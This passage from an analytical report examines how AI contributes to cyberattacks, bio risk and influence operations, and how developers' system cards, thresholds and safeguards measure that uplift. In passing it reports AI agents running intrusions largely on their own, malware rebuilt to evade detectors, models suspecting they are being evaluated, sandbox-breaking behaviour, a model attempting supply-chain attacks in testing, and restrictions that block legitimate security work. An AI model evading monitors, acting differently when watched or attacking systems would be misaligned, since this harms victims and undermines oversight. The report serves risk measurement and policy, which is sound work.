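| Peak request rate | Thousands of requests, at several operations per second | Observed activity |
| AI's share of tactical work | 80 to 90 percent | Estimate from the pace, volume and pattern of activity |
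| Human time to approve a break-in | 2 to 10 minutes, against 1 to 4 hours of AI work | Illustrative example |
| Human time to approve a data theft | 5 to 20 minutes, against 2 to 6 hours of AI work | Illustrative example |

The request rate is good evidence of automation because nobody can type several requests a second, but it does not establish that AI did 80 or 90 percent of the tactical work. "Tactical work" has no natural unit, and an analyst who counted requests would give AI a larger share than one who counted decisions. The share also does not measure how much time AI saved, since Anthropic does not say how long the group would have needed without Claude.

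The time humans spent is a better measure of scale. If each target needed only the two approvals in the examples, one operator could handle between 16 and 68 targets in an eight-hour day. The real number would be lower because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, but Anthropic does not report how many were false or how long the checking took.

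If "a handful" means five, about one target in six was compromised, which would roughly measure how reliably the attacks worked against organisations with real defences. The true rate could be higher, because Anthropic sees only what happened through Claude and may have missed some intrusions. The rate is also per target rather than per attempt, so a target that resisted 50 attempts counts the same as one the group tried once and dropped.

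### Extortion, ransomware and borrowed skill

Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and the criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. The case is evidence of scale because one operator seems to have done work that Anthropic would expect from a team.

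Anthropic doesn't report how many organisations the criminal tried to attack, so the success rate is unknown. The 17 victims could be 85 percent of 20 targets or less than 1 percent of 2,000. Anthropic reports that Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points "with high success rates", but doesn't give a rate. Its simulated example of a session summary lists several abandoned targets, so some attempts probably failed, but it doesn't count them. Anthropic also doesn't report whether anyone paid, so the financial damage is unclear.

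Another case in that report is the usual kind of evidence for skill uplift. A seller based in the UK used Claude to build ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or the evasion features alone. It inferred this from the conversations and did not test what the seller could do without AI. The inference may not hold, because people also ask models for things they could do themselves. Anthropic gives no sales or victim numbers. Working ransomware that nobody bought would still be skill uplift for the seller, but it would not increase the number of attacks.

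The report's North Korean IT workers are a better case, because whether their employers kept them is a kind of outcome measure. These workers got remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities, apparently without being able to write basic code or professional emails themselves. According to public reporting that Anthropic cites, they kept jobs at Fortune 500 companies, so their AI-assisted work must have been good enough to satisfy someone. But Anthropic inferred their level of skill, and workers who lost their jobs quickly may never have appeared in the data.

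### Speed and scale in the 2026 cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for evidence of it in speed, scale and depth. It does not measure how much harm the actor would have caused without AI, so its figures show how fast and how large the operations were but not how much AI added.

In one intrusion, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another actor attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. That actor also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that they all failed, an outcome that published accounts seldom include.

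The most useful record for measuring reliability is that of a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations and their suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 organisations as targets, and the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of them, or a third. That is a high success rate for one person against real organisations, but there is no figure for the same person, or a similar one, working without AI.

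Volume is a poor measure of success in influence operations too. A French advertising firm used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but most of those Anthropic found drew little visible engagement. Anthropic rated the operation at the second-lowest of six levels on a scale of how far such content spreads. Anthropic had also shut the operation down early, which partly explains the low reach.

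### Malware that calls a language model

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported the first malware it had seen that queries a language model while running. It named two families, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, and said that such tools can generate new code during an attack and disguise it from detectors.

PromptFlux and PromptSteal were at different stages. In *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, Larsen, who works on Google's team, calls PromptFlux experimental. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, Google said that PromptFlux could not break into systems by itself, but that it had seen the Russian group APT28 use PromptSteal in Ukraine. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google* quotes Google describing the overall development as "still nascent".

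These findings show that such malware exists and that a state group has used it, but they don't establish a bypass rate. Malware that changes its code may be harder to recognise, but if it depends on an outside AI service, the provider may be able to cut off its access.

CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a later Google estimate, from M-Trends 2026, that the mean time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw has fallen to minus seven days. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, takes this to mean that attackers typically exploit a flaw before a patch exists. But the mean alone cannot show what is typical, because it would also be minus seven if attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 97 days before it. The figure also does not separate attackers who used AI from those who did not.

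### The government attacks of autumn 2026

Official accounts confirm that the autumn 2026 attacks caused disruption and attribute that disruption to AI, but so far they contain almost nothing that could serve as an endpoint.

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and disclosed it on 19 November, calling it "an AI-generated cybercampaign". It had shut down several applications and restored most of them by then. According to Yeni Şafak's *EU Commission confirms AI-generated cyber campaign, no staff-wide breach found*, the Commission had no evidence of a staff-wide breach, although Politico quoted an EU official as saying that the attackers might have compromised a large amount of personal data. The Commission said the scale was hard to judge during the investigation, according to Daily Sabah's *EU confirms it was targeted in cyberattack through use of AI tools*.

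"AI-generated" could mean that AI wrote the tools, chose the weak points or ran the whole attack. *European Commission Targeted By AI Cyberattack* (Evans, 2026) reports the best clue, a CERT-EU statement of 5 November. CERT-EU said it had seen AI-driven activity against the bodies it protects and thought it highly likely that the attackers had used ARTEX, an open-source tool that automates security testing. That judgement was about EU bodies in general, and Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) says only that CERT-EU "reportedly" detected the tool in the Commission attack.

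Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later. According to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), the government said the activity on its networks "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI tools, but did not say whether they had taken any information. The government also said that AI helps attackers find and use known weaknesses more quickly, but it published no timing data to support this claim about efficiency.

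The British account is even less detailed. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools had enabled an attack on the welfare and pensions department, which forced some services offline. This is not enough information to determine how AI contributed to the attack.

Norway's National Security Authority reported in October that successful cyber operations against Norwegian businesses had tripled in six months. This figure compares successes with an earlier period, but the statement that Evans quotes does not mention AI. Better detection, more attackers or a few widely shared software flaws could also explain the rise.

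### Where the field and the laboratory agree

The records support the tests most clearly on speed and scale. Single operators have attacked dozens of organisations at once, and agents have done hours of work between short human reviews. Several developers and agencies have reported such operations independently, so a mistake in any one account would not weaken this evidence much. How much AI multiplied the attackers' speed or reach is still unknown.

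The evidence that AI gives attackers new skills is weaker than the evidence that it increases their efficiency and scale. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but some of the people in its cases had relevant training. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company. Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique.

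Newer models may add abilities that recorded misuse doesn't yet show. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model, none of the misuse in the September 2026 report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. The field evidence therefore comes from weaker models than those with the best results on AISI's ranges, and the weaker models usually had safeguards that laboratory tests switch off.

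The evidence is weakest for evasion. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products recognised it, and Anthropic concludes that such a group could in theory change its tools faster than defenders can update theirs. Anthropic doesn't report a bypass rate or how long each version went undetected. Selection bias is also worst for evasion, because attacks that nobody notices go unreported, so even a complete collection of known incidents would underestimate how often evasion works.

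### What incident reports would need to record

An incident could count towards an endpoint if reports recorded a few more facts about it.

| Role | What to record | Possible comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Skill uplift | Evidence of what the actor could do before using AI | The actor's own earlier work |
| Efficiency | Human hours, elapsed time and model charges, including time spent checking false findings | Similar operations without AI |
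| Scale | Number of operators and every target attempted each week | The same group before it adopted AI |
| Reliability | All attempts, successes and the point where each failure stopped | Attacks without AI on similar targets |
| Evasion | Detector, version, alerts raised and time until someone noticed | Handmade tools against the same detector |

Reports should also say how investigators knew that the attacker used AI. If investigators infer AI use from an attack's speed, AI-assisted attacks will look faster than others by definition, and slow AI-assisted attacks will be counted in the comparison group. Prompts from a developer's logs or traces of a known tool avoid this circularity.

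The standard vocabulary also needs to change. Guru and colleagues point out that the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue has no entries for an AI that links the stages of an attack by itself. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, but it used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used.

Failed attempts are the hardest to collect because the records are split between organizations. A developer may have the prompts for an attack without knowing how it ended, while the company that blocked it may never learn that the attacker used AI. Matching the two sets of records for a random sample of banned accounts, rather than the most notable ones, would give a success rate that counts failures too. If a group's attacks slowed after a ban cut off its access to a model, and similar groups' attacks did not, the difference would give a rough estimate of the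 model's contribution, provided the group had not switched to another model.

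## Which endpoints developers and government institutes report

Developers and testing institutes know how many attempts a model made, how many failed and what each one cost, which investigators of real attacks rarely find out. They could report endpoints for most of the five contribution roles, and this section examines which ones they publish.

For this check, an endpoint counts as reported only if the publisher gives a number, a unit and the test conditions. Whether there is a comparator is a separate question, because a figure can be precise without showing what AI adds.

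Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to find software flaws illustrate the rule. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company tested the model on 1,829 already public vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. This result counts under the rule, with another model as the comparator.

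Two other claims in the same article do not count as endpoints. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found, but the article gives no total and does not describe the test. An engineer at Mozilla said the model "roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics" of its predecessor, which could mean twice as many bugs, twice as many serious ones or twice as many per hour.

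### The figures by role and domain

The newest cards are OpenAI's for GPT-6.2, published on 17 November 2026, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives OpenAI's main cybersecurity results, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's biology results.

The table combines these with figures from AISI, SecureBio and Irregular, and from two specialised publications, OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic's report on recorded misuse. Some entries come from accounts of the cards, which can leave figures out, so a developer may have measured something even where the entry is "none".

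| Role | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill uplift | SecureBio: about 61 percent on virology questions, against 21.6 percent for experts. AISI: odds ratio of 4.7 for written protocols, against internet only | AISI and RAND: completion up 18 points for novices on the easiest attack, against novices without AI | None |
| Efficiency | Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz: 15 working days to reproduce experts' submissions without the model (graders' estimate) | AISI: median run of 15.4 hours and $168, no human comparator | None |
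| Scale | None | OpenAI: 948 Linux exploits from a ten-day project, against 166 from an earlier run | Anthropic: 8,913 fake news articles, a total and not a rate |
| Reliability | None | OpenAI: 53.5 percent of exploit attempts, against 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic: 89.6 percent of known flaws, against 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5. AISI: 12 of 12 runs, against none for GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
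| Evasion | SecureBio: 69.8 percent, a mixed score and not a bypass rate | Irregular: 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, detectors unnamed | None |

As expected, the table mostly shows accuracy and success rates, with few figures for throughput, human time or bypass rates. Nine of its 12 figures meet the rule, and six of those nine measure how often a model or a person gets something right. Human time appears once, as an estimate. The only throughput figure is for discovering flaws, not attacking victims. Neither evasion figure is a bypass rate for a named detector. The selection of reports is small and uneven, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

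OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-science model, follows the same pattern in its list of eight biological and chemical tests. Judging by their titles, four test knowledge or troubleshooting, and four test predictions or analysis in molecular biology. None of the titles suggests a trial with people, a measurement of time or cost, or a test against a detector.

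Developers and government institutes report the cost and duration of model runs more often than one might expect. AISI published both for Zero Energy, and OpenAI published the cost for its Linux project. Government institutes also use costs to compare models. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. This comparison doesn't measure how much AI saves an attacker.

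The two human trials in the table come from AISI's research programme, not a developer's card. They have the right comparator for skill uplift, but they tested particular models at a particular time, so developers cannot simply reuse their results in a new model's card.

Developers and government institutes report the fewest endpoints for influence operations. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card does not include persuasion among its tracked categories, so it sets no capability threshold for it. The little evidence available comes from recorded misuse, which usually shows how much someone published but not how many people changed their minds.

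### What a success rate leaves out

OpenAI's strongest new cyber figure comes from an internal test on flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, the engine that runs its web code. All the flaws had become public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 50.5 percent for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

The success rates make Astra and Sol look almost equally useful to an attacker. They look very different once price comes in. Infobae gives Astra's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Sol's as $2 and $10. If both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, a success would cost nearly four times as much with Astra:

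**(price ratio of 4) × (50.5 ÷ 53.5) = 3.8**

Under the same assumption, the model charge per success would be roughly 53 percent lower for GPT-6.2 Astra than for the older GPT-6 Astra, because its prices are 20 percent lower and it succeeds 1.7 times as often. The real drop could be larger, since OpenAI says the new models get better results with less output. Readers need the token counts to check this, and OpenAI could publish them at almost no extra expense because it has to record them to run the test.

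Developers publish speed figures when they are selling a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the models generate output up to 30 percent faster than their predecessors and formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Customers can also buy a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. These figures describe ordinary use, so readers cannot work out from them how long an attack takes.

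The same results can make an improvement look small or large. Mythos 5.2 found 10 percent more known vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 and missed 44 percent fewer (about 190 of 1,829, compared with about 342). The second comparison is more useful to a defender who wants to know what remains unfound. Neither comparison measures how often Mythos finds unpublished flaws, and a model may do better on known ones because its training data described them.

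### An estimate of human time

Anthropic's biological exercise is an exception in the table because it tries to measure efficiency for experts. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages or rare earths. Graders who assessed the submissions estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. For Opus 5.5, the estimate was 8.4 days.

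Participants seem to have had 16 hours, or about two working days. If they used all of it, the estimate implies that Mythos 5.2 made them 7.5 times as fast. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.

These figures are graders' opinions about a comparison that nobody ran. Graders who see a long, well-referenced report may overestimate how long an expert would need, since an expert might reach the same conclusion more directly. The estimate may also have risen from 8.4 to 15 days because the newer model produced longer submissions in the same time. It is also unclear whether 15 working days means one person's time or a team's.

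The larger problem is that no submission in this exercise has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Saving 13 days on a plan that would fail does not put an attacker 13 days ahead, and the attacker may lose time by trying it. An efficiency figure for this task should divide the time spent by the number of feasible plans, which may be zero, judging by the published scores.

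Such an estimate is still better than none, because it concerns experts and gives a quantity that a later study could check. Anthropic could ask a few similar teams to attempt the same scenarios without a model, or with an older one, and see how far they get in 16 hours.

### Why the conditions matter

The same model can have a success rate of 100 percent on one target and 0 percent on another, even when the testers, AISI and Irregular, call both hardened. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on AISI's Zero Energy network. Infobae reports that in Irregular's tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model in those tests succeeded against a fully hardened target, and Irregular's 15 most difficult challenges remained unsolved.

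The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Zero Energy was a whole network with no defenders watching it and a better starting position than intended, while Irregular's challenges were separate targets. But a headline that a model "can" or "cannot" break into hardened systems would be wrong either way. In September, Irregular had also found that GPT-6 Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened ones.

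Readers sometimes have to gather the conditions from several documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, refers readers to the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards for its approach to safeguards because little had changed. This avoids repetition but makes it harder to see exactly which safeguards protected the model.

Reported conditions can also change after publication. Two days after releasing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic corrected it to say that Fable 5 had done best on a business simulation at high effort, not maximum. The error was small and unrelated to misuse, but it shows why a figure should be reported with its setting. Someone trying to repeat the result at maximum effort would have spent more and scored lower.

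Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Reports of capability test scores would be more useful if they included how often the model expressed such suspicion during the test.

### Figures about safeguards

Many numbers in system cards fit none of the five roles because they measure safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, for example, has separate tests for fixed jailbreak prompts and for jailbreaks that develop over several turns.

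Anthropic sells its newest model in two forms to separate protection from capability. Mythos has looser safeguards and is sold to vetted organisations, while Fable is available to everyone. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60 percent fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

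A filter of this kind may block fewer requests because it raises fewer false alarms about legitimate work, which is what Anthropic claims, or because it misses more harmful requests. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful, and the new one blocks 450. If those 450 include all 100 harmful requests, the filter has improved. If they include only 50, half of the harmful requests the old filter blocked now get through. Blocks fall by 55% in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring the share of harmful requests missed.

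SecureBio's BioTIER test is designed to avoid this ambiguity because it measures both the refusal of hazardous biology questions and compliance with harmless ones.

When Fable blocks a request, a weaker model may still answer it. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.8 for blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for blocked biology requests. How well blocking protects against misuse therefore depends on how much the weaker model helps. A card that reported only the block rate would leave out that help.

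### Thresholds and the endpoints used to judge them

Developers take stronger precautions when a model crosses a threshold in their safety policies. OpenAI treated both GPT-6.2 models as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and Infobae reports that the company tightened the default restrictions on riskier cyber requests. OpenAI admits that the restrictions obstruct some legitimate vulnerability research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Because threshold decisions can hinder legitimate work, the evidence behind them should ideally match what the thresholds describe.

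In the next table, the definitions for Google, Meta and xAI, and OpenAI's definition of "High", come from each company's 2025 framework.

| Developer and threshold | What the threshold describes | Kind of evidence reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Meaningful help for novices in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Knowledge and troubleshooting tests, often with expert scores |
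| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Finding and exploiting flaws across many hardened systems, or novel attacks from start to finish | Exploit success rates and outside tests |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Graded expert exercise, estimates of time |
| Google, cyber uplift | Enough help with attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Success on hacking challenges |
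| Meta, Critical | Uniquely enabling a catastrophic scenario | Knowledge scores compared with other models |
| xAI, restricted requests | Answering fewer than one in 20 | Refusal rate |

OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps people compared with the tools available in 2021, which a knowledge test cannot measure. As with Claude Opus 4, high knowledge scores can justify precautions, but a drop of a few points would not justify relaxing them. Whether to relax them could become a question for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz notes regressed slightly on the tests for this level.

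In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI classed as Critical for cyber capability, even though it failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. That failure does not necessarily contradict the classification, because the threshold has two alternative conditions and OpenAI may have relied on other targets or on precaution. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work with the model to a group of testers. Treating a borderline model as dangerous is sensible, but the label then does not show which endpoint determined the classification.

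Google's threshold is the most ambitious because it is defined by expected harm, which is what the risk equation calculates. Properly judging whether a model has reached it would require an estimate of every factor in that equation, and success on hacking challenges helps estimate only one of them.

Meta's comparison with other openly available models suits a threshold based on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, but it still uses knowledge as a proxy for the ability to act.

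Only xAI's threshold uses the same quantity as its endpoint, so the result directly determines the decision. But that quantity is a refusal rate, which doesn't measure capability. A model that answers one request in 25 therefore passes even if that answer could cause severe harm, while a model that answers every request fails even if its answers are all harmless.

### A threshold without a number

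Anthropic's CB-2 decisions show that much still depends on judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, although the estimated time saving had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5.

Mowshowitz agrees with the latest decision but complains that nobody knows what result would have reversed it. Each model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic looks at all the evidence together and decides that the change is too small to matter. He doubts that this method would give advance warning of the model that finally matters. Anthropic could address this by setting a threshold for the feasibility score in advance. If it had said, for example, that two submissions scoring 6 or more would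 trigger CB-2, the current maximum of 3 would be more reassuring.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in one of its newer tests, where it does not yet have even an indicative threshold for concerning uplift. In the test, a simulated laboratory exercise by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms. According to OpenAI's description, which Turner quotes, the model designed the experiments, operated the instruments, handled the samples and recovered from mistakes without further instructions, over what would have been several weeks of work.

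It is reasonable to run a new test before deciding what its results mean, and a poorly chosen threshold could be worse than none. But a company that sets the threshold after several models have been tested could place it just above its own latest score. The company could avoid suspicion of this by asking an outside group to set the threshold before the group sees the results.

People can still disagree when they have a number. Mowshowitz disputes another of Anthropic's decisions, about whether its models speed up AI research enough to cross a different threshold. METR had estimated that AI was accelerating this research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a newer internal model, which Mowshowitz considers close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Readers can at least see that the disagreement is about whether 1.9 is right and whether it applies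 to the released model.

### What reporting rules ask for

The existing rules mostly ask publishers to describe their chosen tests well. They leave the choice of endpoint largely to the developer.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to covering all the roles. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which covers influence operations. Companies that sign it agree to model how each risk could come about and to estimate its probability and severity. But the estimate can be qualitative, and the detailed report goes to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. A company could therefore comply without publishing any throughput or bypass rate. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

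NIST's draft guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is voluntary. Its most useful idea is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Applying this idea fully would require a comparator for every figure. The usual comparison in the cyber column, with the developer's previous model, would not be enough, because it measures progress between models rather than the difference from having no AI.

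STREAM (2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. It covers how a test relates to a threat, how the evaluators built and graded it, how they elicited the model's best performance, how the model and a baseline performed, and how the developer interpreted the result. A card that followed STREAM would satisfy the rule used for the table, but it could still report only question-and-answer tests, because STREAM sets a standard for each evaluation and not for the collection.

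SecureBio aims to follow the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which covers independent assessments, and reviews its own work against it in the full report on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. This is a good reason to trust its scores more than a developer's own, but the scores still apply only to the endpoint that was tested. For example, SecureBio tested whether an agent can rebuild published biological AI tools. With safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 77.9 and 106.6 percent of the published baselines, depending on the task. The comparator is clear, but the figures measure the quality of the result, not the hours it would save a biologist or how often an attempt would fail.

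Much of this would be fixed if cards gave a figure for each role and domain, or a one-line reason for leaving it out. "Not measured" would be an acceptable entry, and it would stop readers from taking a missing figure for evasion or scale as reassurance.

### Reasons for leaving endpoints out

Some results are too dangerous to publish. When two pandemic scientists tried to get ideas for new threats from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published only their general verdict. In the passage Turner quotes, the company explains that specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas. Publishing a bypass rate for a named DNA synthesis company would carry a similar risk, since an attacker could use it to choose where to place an order.

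This argument justifies withholding methods and identities much better than it justifies withholding numbers. SecureBio published its screening-evasion score without explaining how the agents evaded screening. An evaluator could likewise publish a true bypass rate without the method or the detector's name, give the detector's maker time to install an update, and send the full details to a regulator. Secrecy is also a weak explanation for the absence of costs and hours, which are rarely hazardous in themselves, though a very low cost might attract attention.

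Expense and time are better reasons in the case of human trials. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio received access. The laboratory trial with 153 participants would not have fit in that period, since it needed eight weeks for laboratory access alone. A developer that had to wait for such a trial before every release would either release far less often or start testing unfinished models.

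A trial doesn't have to be tied to a release. A developer could run one each year on a model that is already available and use it to check whether the cheaper tests predict anything. Expense doesn't explain why reports omit token counts, running times and the number of failed attempts, since an automated test produces these anyway and reporting them would usually take one line in a table.

The third reason is saturation. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the public ExploitBench test when it launched. A developer can reasonably stop reporting success rates on a test that every new model will pass, but the test may still separate models by cost and time. AISI reported that both Astra models succeeded in all their completed runs on Zero Energy, but that the newer one needed about a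 third of the time and two fifths of the money.

Another, simpler reason may be that nobody in the company needs a more precise measurement once a model has crossed a threshold, because it would not change the developer's decision. Companies have less cause to mention this reason. But a bank deciding how many fraud investigators to hire, or a government deciding whether DNA screening needs new rules, has to know which factor is rising and how fast. The developer is often the only organisation that can measure this before the model is on sale.
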